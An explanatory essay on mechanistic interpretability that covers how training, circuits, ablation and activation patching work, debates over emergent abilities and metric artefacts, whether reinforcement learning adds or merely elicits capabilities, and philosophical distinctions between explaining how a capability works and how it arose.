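# What would count as explaining how an AI model acquired a capability

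## What do training, circuits and mechanisms mean here?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that studies how the internal parts of neural networks produce their behaviour. Researchers take a trained model, trace which of its parts contribute to some task, and often present the result as an explanation of why the model can do that task. Some also use the same parts to explain why the ability appeared during training. Judging such claims requires both experiments and a view of what an explanation is, which philosophers of science have written about extensively.

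A capability is something a model can reliably do when suitably prompted or tested. We need to explain how models acquire capabilities because nobody programs them in. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) points out that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. People therefore discover a model's capabilities after it has learned them.

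### Training

A neural network is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. A language model is a neural network that takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for each possible next token. At the start of training, the weights are random, so the predictions are useless.

The loss is a single number that measures how bad the predictions are. For language models it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, averaged over many tokens. A model that gave the right token a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 on it; at 0.9 the loss is 0.11. Gradient descent is the procedure that brings this number down. For each weight, the computer calculates the slope of the loss, which is how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly and all the others stayed put.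 It then changes every weight at once by a small amount:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the loss

The computer repeats this with new text, often hundreds of thousands of times. The rule contains no term for grammar or arithmetic. If the finished model can add, the small steps led to weights that let it add. That explains little about how the model learned addition, because the same explanation fits anything a model has learned.

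Developers save copies of the weights during training, and each saved copy is a checkpoint. Researchers can run a checkpoint like any other model, so a series of them lets researchers test what the model could do at step 1,000, at step 10,000 and so on. A training run also involves random choices, mainly the starting weights and the order of the training text. The seed is the number that fixes those choices. Two runs with the same data and settings but different seeds produce two models that may or may not work the same way.

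### Inside a transformer

Most of the language models that interpretability researchers study are transformers, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer begins by turning each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. From then on every position in the text has its own running list of numbers, and each layer of the network adds to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and all the layers communicate through it. If one leaves out a rescaling step, a layer does this:

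stream after the layer = stream before it + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP

An attention head moves information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. One calculation in the head determines how much each earlier position counts, and a separate one determines what information the head moves from it. A layer normally has many heads, which work in parallel and each add their output to the stream. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) comes after the heads in each layer and works on each position separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a long survey of the field, associates MLPs with transforming information and retrieving facts. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into a score, called a logit, for each possible next token. A higher logit means a higher probability.

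The weights stay fixed after training, while the activations, the numbers that pass through the stream and the heads, are computed anew for every prompt. Because each component adds its output to a shared total, a researcher can remove one component's contribution and leave the others' in place at that point in the network. But later components use the outputs of earlier ones, so an early change can alter later outputs too.

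### Circuits, ablation and activation patching

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers say carries out a particular task. Barez and colleagues write that researchers in one common line of work define the capability by a set of test prompts and count a circuit as successful if it recovers the model's performance on them. This property is called faithfulness.

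Suppose a small transformer correctly continues the prompt "Ana lives in Oslo. Ben lives in Rome. Ana lives in" with "Oslo", using three attention heads. Early in the network, a labelling head copies each resident's name to the position of the city that follows, so the stream at "Oslo" also contains "Ana" and the stream at "Rome" also contains "Ben". A name-carrying head copies the last name in the text to the final position. Later in the network, a copying head at the final position matches that name against the labels and copies the corresponding city. These three heads form a circuit, with connections from the first two to the third.

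Ablation tests whether a component matters by removing its contribution. The experimenter runs the prompt, replaces the output of one head with zeros, lets the rest of the model compute as usual, and measures how the answer changes. A convenient measure is the logit of "Oslo" minus the logit of "Rome". If this margin collapses, the head mattered. Zero is an arbitrary replacement, though, since nothing makes it a network's natural value for "no information". Many researchers therefore insert the component's average output over a set of texts instead, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider slightly more principled.

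Activation patching replaces a component's output with its output from another run of the same model. The experimenter picks a second prompt that differs from the first in one respect, such as "Ana lives in Oslo. Ben lives in Rome. Ben lives in", runs the model on it and saves the activations. They then run the first prompt again, replace one head's output with the saved one, and measure the margin. The experimenter changes nothing else, so any change in the answer comes from the effect of the difference between the prompts on that head's output.

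With invented figures, the results might look like this:

| What the experimenter does while running the Ana prompt | Margin of "Oslo" over "Rome" |
|---|---|
| Nothing | +4 |
| Sets any one of the three heads to zero | 0 |
| Gives the name-carrying head its output from the Ben prompt | −4 |
| Gives the labelling head its output from the Ben prompt | +4 |

In the last row, patching the labelling head does not change the answer, although this head is as much a part of the circuit as the others. The two prompts are identical up to the final sentence, so the labelling head writes the same labels in both, and the patch replaces its output with an identical copy. If the second prompt were instead "Ben lives in Oslo. Ana lives in Rome. Ana lives in", patching the labelling head would flip the answer and patching the name-carrying head would do nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a patching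 experiment finds the components that deal with the difference between two prompts, and that it supports no conclusion about behaviour outside the set of prompts the experimenter used.

The direction of the patch also matters. Suppose the second prompt shares no names or cities with the first. Inserting its activations into the Ana run, one head at a time, damages the answer at each of the three heads, which suggests that each is necessary. Inserting activations from the Ana run into the unrelated run tests whether a head is sufficient to restore "Oslo". Only the copying head is sufficient, because the other two have already acted by that point in the Ana run and its output contains the result. Restoring either of the others alone does not restore the answer, because the copying head depends on both. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions are not symmetric, and that a researcher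 who uses only one may miss most of a circuit.

Redundancy creates the opposite problem. Some models contain backup heads, which do little until an experimenter disables another head, then take over part of its job. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the backup compensated for about 0.7 of the lost effect, so ablation showed only the remaining 0.3. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compared several ways of corrupting the prompt and scoring the output, and found that these choices could lead to different interpretations of the same model. To test a connection and not just a component, researchers use path patching, a finer version of activation patching in which the replaced output reaches only one chosen component downstream.

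### Mechanisms

Philosophers of science use the word "mechanism" for a kind of structure that scientists cite in explanations. In *Thinking About Mechanisms* (2000), Machamer, Darden and Craver define a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they bring about regular changes from a starting condition to a finishing one. Their main examples come from biology. For instance, one nerve cell signals to another by releasing molecules that drift across a gap, bind to receptors and change the second cell's voltage. The cells, molecules and receptors are the entities, and releasing, drifting and binding are the activities. The mechanism needs both, in the right places and in the right order. They also remark that pneumonia goes away because of what penicillin does, not because of penicillin as such.

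The phenomenon, or explanandum, is the thing to be explained. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), every mechanism is a mechanism of some phenomenon, and its boundaries depend on what is relevant to that phenomenon. For example, "the model outputs Oslo and not Rome" and "the model outputs a city and not a fruit" are different phenomena. The three heads above bear on the first but may have little to do with the second.

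Machamer and colleagues call an incomplete description of a mechanism a sketch. If a mechanism is drawn as A → B → C, each arrow stands for an activity, and an arrow that nobody can fill in is a gap in the explanation. Their example is protein synthesis. A diagram that the biochemist Paul Zamecnik drew in 1953 showed where the energy came from and where in the cell the assembly happened, but it had no step that put the amino acids in order. James Watson's 1954 version filled that gap by proposing that RNA had holes of different shapes and that each amino acid dropped into the hole that fitted it. The proposal was wrong, since the RNA in question turned out to be much the same from species to species while the proteins differed. Machamer and colleagues grant that it still made protein synthesis intelligible, because it showed how the process might work. A diagram of attention heads can likewise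 be intelligible but false of the model.

Interpretability researchers did not take the word straight from this literature. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace "mechanistic interpretability" to Chris Olah, who first used it publicly in 2020 in a series of articles by OpenAI researchers on image models. The dominant method was then the saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most affect a classification, and doubts about it were growing. Olah wanted a name that distinguished the study of circuits from saliency methods. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic explained the term by analogy with a programmer who reconstructs readable source code from a compiled program. The meaning has since broadened. Saphra and Wiegreffe count four uses. The strictest covers only research that finds causal mechanisms between a network's input and its output, and the loosest covers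 any interpretability research.

In its loosest use, "mechanistic" implies nothing specific about an explanation. Most explicit definitions are stricter. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) requires explanations to be about the network itself, refer to real entities in it, trace causes, and be falsifiable. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) holds that researchers in the field are seeking mechanistic explanations in the philosophers' sense, whether or not they describe their work that way.

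If so, a researcher who claims to have found a mechanism has to say what phenomenon it is a mechanism of, which takes careful study of the model's behaviour before anyone examines its internals. The researcher also has to show what the parts do, using interventions such as ablation and patching, because activations can correlate with the right answer without helping to produce it. The parts must belong to the mechanism and not merely accompany it, a relation that philosophers call constitutive relevance. The causal chain should also have no gaps. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that some researchers now reserve the term for a complete causal path from input to output, a standard that most of the field's early work fails. The three heads in the Oslo example would fail it as well, since we haven't explained how the labelling head distinguishes a name from any other word.

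Williams and colleagues argue that a network need not have a single correct division into parts, so researchers are not obliged to find one, although people often assume they are. Biologists describe organs, cells and molecules without holding that only one of these levels is real. The best division of a network may likewise depend on what the researcher wants to understand or control.

All of this concerns a model at one moment, but a capability develops over the course of training. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) says that mechanistic interpretability has generally prioritized describing what trained networks have learned over explaining how and why those mechanisms form. Suppose we have two checkpoints from a single training run. Given prompts like the one about Ana, the earlier model picks between the two cities no better than chance, and the later one is right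 almost every time. A researcher examines the later checkpoint, finds the three heads, ablates and patches them with results like those in the table, and claims that this circuit explains how the model acquired the capability. What has the researcher explained?

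## When has a model really gained a capability?

Before we ask whether the three heads explain the difference between the two checkpoints, we need to know what the difference is. The model may have learned to match residents with cities between the two checkpoints. The earlier checkpoint may already have been able to do this but responded badly to this form of prompt. Or the model may have been improving for thousands of steps while its score stayed at chance. An explanation of one of these changes would not explain the others.

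### Having a capability

A single right answer is weak evidence that a model has a capability. A program that prints random tokens will eventually print the correct sum of two numbers, but we wouldn't say it can add. This is why the definition of a capability includes the word "reliably".

Reliable success can still be a coincidence. In the prompt about Ana, the right answer, Oslo, is the first city in the text, so a model that always repeats the first city would score 100% on a test made up of such prompts. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, did well on standard tests of whether one sentence follows from another, largely because it relied on shortcuts such as the number of words the sentences shared. Its accuracy dropped on examples where the shortcuts gave the wrong answer. A model can also score well because it has memorised the test answers from its training text. Testers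 can look for such coincidences by changing the prompt. The answer should change if they ask about Ben instead of Ana, but stay the same if they replace "lives in" with "resides in".

Failing a test is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks a capability, either. People who can read may fail to read a sign in the dark, so psychologists distinguish competence from performance. A language model's score can depend heavily on the wording of the prompt, whether the prompt includes worked examples, and how the software picks tokens from the model's probabilities, none of which changes the model's weights. Elicitation is the search for conditions that bring out what a model can do.

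To exclude coincidences, the definition must also require that the model's outputs be best explained as responses to the task and not to something else. A prompt that contains the answer would fail this condition. But a chatbot that usually refuses to write hate speech is still capable of writing it if a clever prompt reliably gets it to.

### What "emergent" means

Researchers often describe capabilities as emergent. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, distinguish three claims that go by this name:

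- A capability improves sharply as the model or its training data grows.
- A model can do something that nobody specifically trained it to do.
- A model that learned only to predict tokens has formed an internal model of what the tokens describe. The usual example is a transformer that saw nothing but lists of moves in the board game Othello and came to represent the state of the board.

A capability can be emergent in one of these senses but not the others. For example, a model may gradually get better at legal reasoning even though nobody trained it for law. It may also improve suddenly at arithmetic that its developers trained it to do.

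Krakauer and colleagues do not think the evidence for any of the three is complete. In physics, the bulk properties of a fluid are emergent because a few quantities, such as pressure, predict how it behaves without reference to individual molecules. They would use "emergent" only when researchers have found comparable summary variables inside the network, and a jump in a test score does not show that any exist. They point out that a computer program may do nothing useful until its last piece is in place, which does not make the result emergent.

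Most of the literature uses "emergent" in a weaker sense, for a capability that appears abruptly, or that nobody predicted, as training or model size increases. Training and size need separate treatment because only a graph of scores against training steps follows a single model as it changes. On a graph of scores against model size, every point is a different model, so a jump between two points does not show a change in either model.

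### Sudden jumps and the choice of metric

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and collects dozens of examples. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, the scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training computation, then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters (weights). Scores for Google's LaMDA models followed the same pattern but rose at 68 billion. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than guessing. Google's PaLM did better than guessing at 540 billion.

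Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, blamed the metric. Suppose an answer is 10 tokens long and the model gets each token right with probability *p*. Exact match, which gives credit only if the whole answer is right, then has an expected score of

exact match = *p*¹⁰

if errors on different tokens are independent. Now let *p* rise in equal steps:

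| Probability that each token is right | Exact match | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 5.0 |
| 0.65 | 0.01 | 3.5 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |

The exact-match score barely moves in the first two rows and then rises sharply, although the model improves by the same amount each time. The last column falls in a straight line. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors are not really independent, but the curves they get from this formula look much like the published ones. Multiple-choice scoring has a similar effect, because a question's score jumps from 0 to 1 when the right option becomes the most probable.

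"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in ability come from the choice of metric, using four models from the GPT-3 family. Scoring the same answers to arithmetic problems by the number of wrong tokens turned the jumps into smooth improvement. The paper also used a larger set of problems, since 100 problems are too few to reliably distinguish a success rate of one in a thousand from zero. On the larger test, even the smallest model beat chance under exact match. Of the emergent abilities that others had reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92% appeared under just two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade.

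Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They noted that exact-match scoring could hide gradual progress, and on six BIG-Bench tasks they found that the loss was already falling in small models whose scores were still near chance. But they considered this an incomplete explanation, partly because jumps also occur in classification tasks, where a model doesn't have to get a long answer entirely right.

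The choice of metric affects how a jump should be explained. If *p* rises steadily, exact match can take off without anything special happening inside the network at that point, and a researcher who looks there for a newly formed circuit may be looking for the cause of an arithmetical effect. Exact match is still useful, because a sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a user benefits when the score goes from 0.11 to 0.60. But that rise is explained by both the gradual improvement in *p* and the formula that converts *p* to exact match, and only the improvement in *p* has to do with learning.

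### Jumps that survive a smooth metric

Some thresholds remain under continuous metrics. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models and plotted their test scores against their pre-training loss, which is the loss on the general text a model first learns from. Models with the same loss did about equally well, whatever their size. Scores improved from the beginning on eight of the 12 tests, but stayed at chance on the other four until the loss fell to about 2.2. Those four were MMLU (a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects), its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and a set of math word problems in each language. For the two exams, Du and colleagues also measured the probability that the model gave to the correct option, a continuous metric, and found the same threshold.

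A third metric, the Brier score, gave a less clear-cut result because it had already been falling before the threshold. It adds up the squared errors in the probabilities that a model gives to the answer options, so lower is better. Schaeffer and colleagues had used this score to show that LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tests were an artefact, so the early fall seems to support them. Du and colleagues reply that a better Brier score does not always mean better performance on the task. For example, on questions with four options, a model that puts all its probability on an option picked at random has an average score of 1.5. A model that gives every option 25% scores 0.75, though it knows no more of the answers. A smooth improvement in the Brier score can therefore be as misleading as a sudden jump on another metric.

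Du and colleagues also found that scores climbed gradually, rather than jumping, once the loss was below 2.2. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports a more abrupt change in a small transformer, where several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, jumped together. It is hard to see how the choice of one metric could produce simultaneous jumps in several measures.

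### Jumps that disappear in an average

Conversely, a smooth loss curve does not rule out sudden changes during training. The appearance of induction heads, which copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, coincides with a sudden change that is visible even in the loss over all the training text. Many other sudden changes may not be visible there.

Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, trained a network on 64 small tasks simultaneously. Each task was to determine whether two particular bits in a string of zeros and ones were equal, and the network had to learn which two. The loss on each task dropped suddenly, but at different times, and it tended to drop earlier for tasks that came up more often in training. The average loss over all 64 tasks fell smoothly, and its decline was 22.6 times as wide as the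 typical task's. The tasks were separate by design, so the experiment shows that a smooth average can consist of sudden steps, but not that it usually does.

In ordinary text nobody knows in advance what the separate tasks are. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for them by splitting up the loss. They took the loss on each token separately and divided every change in it among different directions in which the weights could move. The contribution of a direction is roughly

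slope of the token's loss in that direction × distance the weights moved in that direction

plus a correction for curvature. They then grouped together tokens whose loss had changed at similar times along the same direction.

One of Kangaslahti and colleagues' models was a small transformer that added three-digit numbers. When they grouped tokens by their ordinary loss curves, the groups matched digit positions (units, tens and so on) but did not isolate the skill of carrying a one. At most 51% of the tokens in any group involved a carry, compared with 97% in one group found by the new method. About 36% of the new method's groups also showed a breakthrough after the average loss had levelled off, while none of the groups based on ordinary loss curves did. In a model they trained on Wikipedia, many of the groups corresponded to grammatical constructions.

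They conclude that models learn many concepts in sudden steps. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that their method finds meaningful groups. The loss drops sharply along single directions in weight space, while the full loss on the same tokens often stays smooth. If the model's predictions for those tokens improve gradually, we would not ordinarily say it suddenly gained the ability to make them. The evidence also comes from two models with only three layers each.

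### Jumps that depend on the seed

Graphs of scores against model size usually show one training run per size. In one experiment in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, with 200 seeds at each size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the runs fell into two clusters, one that handled the longer numbers and one that mostly failed. As the models grew, the proportion of successful runs rose fairly gradually. Someone who trained only one model at each size could still see a sudden jump in scores, at a size that depended partly on luck.

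Zhao and colleagues still found the clusters when they switched from accuracy to a continuous measure based on loss. They also found a real minimum size. When they varied the number of layers, highly successful runs first appeared at three layers, but models needed more layers before most runs succeeded. A graph with one run per size can therefore make the minimum size look larger than it is.

Training a large language model from scratch 80 times would cost too much, so researchers instead took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model from Alibaba, and reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values with 80 different seeds. They then trained each copy on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 5% of the mixture, most copies scored close to 0%. At 10%, one cluster stayed near 0% and another scored 25% or more. When MMLU made up more than 20% of the mixture, every copy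 scored roughly 25% or more.

Guessing gives 25% on MMLU, so a model that scores 0% is failing to give valid answers. Much of the difference between the two clusters was the ability to reply in multiple-choice format, so a researcher who explained it as learning about law or chemistry would have explained the wrong thing.

### Acquiring a capability or showing one already present

A model may contain knowledge that its answers do not show, and later training may reveal this knowledge without adding to it. The difference between revealing and adding matters more now that developers use reinforcement learning to improve models at mathematics and programming. They start with a base model, which has only been through pre-training. The model writes many attempted solutions, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the solutions that pass more probable. Models often score much higher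 afterwards. This could be because they learned to reason, or because they became more likely to use reasoning they could already do.

A common way to investigate this is pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. With one attempt per problem, the average success rate has risen from 10% to 45%. With 100 attempts per problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only one.

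Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, found this pattern in real models from several families, on tests of mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better when *k* was small, and the base models overtook them when *k* was large. The base models could already produce the solutions that the trained models wrote. Yue and colleagues concluded that the trained models' reasoning abilities came from the base models and did not go beyond them. Distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of a stronger one, could add new patterns of reasoning.

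In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, another Alibaba model, by reinforcement learning with random rewards. Its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when the rewards depended on correct answers. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so they cannot have taught the model any mathematics. Shao and colleagues traced part of the gain to the model's existing habit of writing its reasoning as program code, which it did in 65% of its answers before training and over 90% afterwards. Spurious rewards often failed to improve models from other families, such as Meta's Llama 3 and the Allen Institute's OLMo 2. The result therefore shows that a large gain can come from elicitation alone, but not that gains from reinforcement learning generally do.

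Using a very large *k* to test for capability is a problem because a program that prints random tokens will solve everything given enough attempts. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) therefore sets two thresholds on the probability of success. Below the first, which is close to zero, the model practically cannot solve the problem. Above the second, it solves the problem reliably, so lucky guesses do not count. Many problems lie in between. Suppose training raises the probability of solving a problem from 1% to 90%. The base model's pass@500 was already over 99%, so the model has gained a capability by the standard of reliability but not by pass@500.

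The dispute is therefore only partly about words, because reinforcement learning might also let a model solve problems that were practically impossible for the base model. Suppose a solution takes ten steps, and the base model gets each one right half the time. It will get all ten right about once in a thousand attempts. If training raises the success rate for each step to 95%, the model will solve the problem about 60% of the time. With 30 steps, the base model's chance would be about one in a billion, too small for any practical value of *k* to reveal. The trained model would still succeed about a fifth of the time, even though the base model could already do each step half the time.

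*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues, contrary to Yue and colleagues, that reinforcement learning can extend reasoning beyond the base model if the training problems follow a planned progression, or curriculum. The two positions are compatible if the outcome depends on which problems the model trains on. Yue and colleagues' result is good evidence about the training methods they examined, but much weaker evidence of a limit on reinforcement learning in general.

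### Describing the change

Suppose that the researcher with the two checkpoints described the change like this, with invented figures:

Each prompt names two residents and two cities, in varying order, and asks about one of the residents. The model's accuracy, the share of prompts on which it gives the correct city a higher probability than the other city, rises from 50% to 98% between steps 4,000 and 6,000. The average probability of the correct city has been rising slowly since step 1,000. At step 4,000, rewording the prompt or adding worked examples does not raise accuracy above chance. The same rise in accuracy occurs in 17 of 20 seeds, at some point between steps 3,000 and 9,000.

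This description gives the task, the metric, the attempts at elicitation, the range of seeds and the time course, each of which affects what an explanation based on the three heads has to cover. The varied prompts rule out a model that only repeats the first city. Because the rise began slowly at step 1,000, an account of the change between the two checkpoints would start too late. The failed attempts at elicitation make it less likely that the earlier model could already do the task, though a better prompt might still show that it could.

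Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, point out that researchers who study a phenomenon across seeds implicitly treat the details of each run as noise. That is reasonable for explaining why this training recipe usually produces the capability, but those details are part of the explanation for why this particular model acquired it at step 5,000. The three seeds that failed are useful in either case, because whatever explains the capability in the other 17 should be missing or blocked in them.

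## Is explaining how a capability works the same as explaining how it arose?

The researcher with the two checkpoints now has a description of the change and a circuit of three heads in the later checkpoint. Whether the circuit explains how the model acquired the capability depends on what we are asking. "Why can the model match residents with cities?" could mean "What inside the model lets it do this?" or "How did training produce a model that can do this?"

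### How a glass became fragile, and what makes it fragile

Suppose a glassmaker cools a drinking glass too fast, so it hardens unevenly and is left under internal stress. Later it breaks when someone knocks it lightly against a tap. Ylikoski, in *Causal and constitutive explanation compared*, separates three questions about such a glass: how it became fragile, what makes it fragile, and why it broke. The answers here are, in order, the fast cooling, the stress, and the knock. "Why is the glass fragile?" could be a request for the cooling or for the stress, and Ylikoski calls it a category mistake to give one when the question was about the other.

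An account of the stress is a constitutive explanation, which explains a system's capacity in terms of its parts and how they are organised at one time. An account of the cooling is a causal-history explanation, which philosophers call etiological. The terms "etiological" and "constitutive" come from the philosopher Wesley Salmon's 1984 work. *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations* (Siegel and Craver, 2023) describes them as two ways of placing something among its causes, "from before and from within".

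Robert Cummins divided scientific theories in a similar way in 1983. Transition theories explain a change in a system as the effect of earlier causes, while property theories explain what it is about a system that gives it a property. Smith, in *Neo-Skinnerian Psychology* (1988), quotes Cummins's wording of the two questions these theories answer: "Why did S acquire P?" and "In virtue of what does S have P?" A rule relating cooling speed to fragility would belong to a transition theory, and an account of how stress weakens glass would belong to a property theory.

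Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior*, distinguishes triggering causes from structuring causes. A triggering cause comes before an effect and regularly leads to it. A structuring cause is whatever made that trigger produce that effect. When a light knock breaks an object weakened by fast cooling, the knock is the triggering cause and the fast cooling is a structuring cause. For a language model, the prompt triggers the answer, and the training that set the weights is a structuring cause of it.

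Ylikoski argues that constitutive explanations explain capacities, not events. The stress in the glass explains why it can break easily, which would be true even if nobody ever knocked it. Similarly, the three heads may explain why the later checkpoint can match residents with cities. But acquiring that ability was an event, or a long series of them, so explaining the acquisition requires identifying its causes.

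Constitution also involves no delay. The glass becomes fragile at the same moment it becomes stressed. Suppose the researcher measures the three heads throughout training and finds that they form just as accuracy rises. We would expect this if the capability consists of those heads working together, so it supports the constitutive explanation, but it doesn't show what caused the heads to form.

Ablation and patching can obscure the difference between explaining how a capability works and explaining how it arose, because they are causal experiments. Scientists often use such experiments to investigate constitution, as Ylikoski points out, but ablating or patching a finished model doesn't change how it was trained.

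### When each stage produces the next

Parkkinen (2014), in *Developmental explanation*, argues that explaining how a system develops requires explaining both how its capacities work and how they arose. A developing system gains new capacities partly by using the ones it already has. We therefore need to know what those capacities consist of at each stage and what turned one stage into the next.

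Hot glass is soft because its atoms can still move past one another, which is a constitutive explanation. This softness lets stress relax as the glass cools, if it cools slowly. How slowly it cools depends on the temperature of the oven, which is not part of the glass. Parkkinen likewise argues that explaining how an organism came to have its parts requires factors beyond those parts, such as its interactions with its environment. An earlier abstract by Parkkinen adds that the two aspects of the explanation call for somewhat different evidence. For the glass, measuring the stress in the finished piece does not replace a record of the oven's temperature.

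Training fits this account well, because the slope of the loss depends on the model's current weights. What a model learns from a text therefore depends on what it can already do. Consider a simplified Oslo circuit with just two adjustable numbers: *a*, how strongly the labelling head writes its labels, and *b*, how strongly the copying head reads them. Labels are useless if nothing reads them, and reading is useless if there are no labels, so suppose that the circuit lowers the loss by *a* × *b*. The slope of the loss is then −*b* for the labelling head and −*a* for the copying head, and each training step does this:

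new *a* = *a* + step size × *b*

new *b* = *b* + step size × *a*

If *b* is close to zero, *a* hardly grows, however useful the labels would be later. If both numbers start at 0.01 and the step size is 0.001, both grow by 0.1% per step and reach 1 after about 4,600 steps. After half of those steps, each is only 0.1, so *a* × *b* is 1% of its final value. Most of the improvement comes near the end, although the update rule never changes. To explain this, we need a constitutive account of what the two heads do at each step and a causal account of how the training text and the update rule turned those heads into the next ones.

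Ylikoski's example of a developmental experiment is the gene knockout, in which biologists disable a gene in an embryonic stem cell and look for differences in the adult animal. The equivalent for a network would be to remove a head before training. If the labelling head were removed then, another head might learn to write the labels, and the model would still acquire the capability, even though removing the labelling head after training destroys that capability.

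Knockout experiments usually keep the animals' environment the same, and Ylikoski warns that this can be misleading. A mouse that lacks the gene might seek out different surroundings, which would affect its development. A similar problem can arise in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts, so a small early difference can change what it later learns from. It doesn't arise when a model learns from a fixed set of texts.

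### Does the standard account of mechanisms fit development?

Philosophers developed their accounts of mechanisms mainly for systems that already work, such as a mature nerve cell. Ordinary causal explanations assume a set-up and describe what happens when something acts on it. In development the set-up itself changes, a point Ylikoski credits to Mc Manus's *Development and mechanistic explanation* (2012).

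In *Evolutionary Developmental Biology and the Limits of Philosophical Accounts of Mechanistic Explanation*, Brigandt objects to the usual picture of a mechanism as a fixed stock of parts that work through a regular sequence from start to finish. Embryos have temporary parts and produce new types of parts. Biologists also want to know how development would respond to disturbances, including why it often reaches the same result despite them. A description of how the parts normally operate doesn't cover that. Brigandt adds that some of these explanations require equations, contrary to Craver's view that mathematical models usually describe without explaining.

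The objection about parts applies to networks in a modified form. A transformer normally has the same number of heads throughout training, but the future labelling head labels nothing before training. If "labelling head" means a head that does this job, training created a new part. A diagram of the finished circuit would also leave out any head that helped early on and later stopped. The two-number example supports Brigandt's point about equations, since saying that "the heads reinforce each other" does not explain why the improvement comes so late.

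Defenders of mechanistic explanation accept part of this criticism. *Mechanistic explanation and the nature-nurture controversy* grants that looking for mechanisms has made it easy for biologists and psychologists to study only the mature organism. But it argues that the approach can still explain development because it emphasises how parts are organised and allows for systems that organise themselves. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science also treats "How do children develop the capacity for episodic recall?" (memory of particular events) as a request for a mechanism, as it does a question about how people store such memories.

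This reply works if a mechanism can include the process that builds and changes its parts, but it does not help a researcher who has described only the finished parts.

### Three questions about acquisition

Ylikoski treats explanations as answers to contrastive questions: why is this so, rather than something else? We might ask why one glass is fragile while the glass next to it is sturdy. Both are made of the same material, so the material cannot explain the difference, but the way they cooled might. "How did the model acquire the capability?" combines at least three questions of this kind:

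| Question | What to compare the run with | What might explain the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the model acquire the capability at all? | A run that never acquired it | Training text, number of layers, seed |
| Why at that point in training? | A run that acquired it earlier or later | Starting weights, step size, how often relevant text came up |
| Why by this algorithm? | A run that learned to do the task in another way | Mixture of training text, architecture, seed |

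The circuit in the final model does not answer any of them by itself.

Suppose that in the invented example, where 17 of 20 seeds acquired the capability, the three failures all lack the circuit. We would then know how the finished models differ, but not why training built the circuit in one group but not the other. A better answer would include something about the training. Biderman and colleagues, for instance, cite several studies in which models learned to combine concepts systematically only if those concepts had appeared in varied contexts during training.

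Biderman and colleagues point out that even "which training examples were responsible?" can mean two things. One method estimates what would happen if developers shuffled the data and trained again, while another estimates how much each example contributed to this particular model, given the order of training. Later examples have more influence, so the answers can differ.

Timing is the clearest case. In the two-number example, suppose another seed starts both numbers at 0.001 instead of 0.01. They then take about 6,900 steps to reach 1, rather than 4,600. The finished circuits are identical, so nothing in them can explain the 2,300-step delay.

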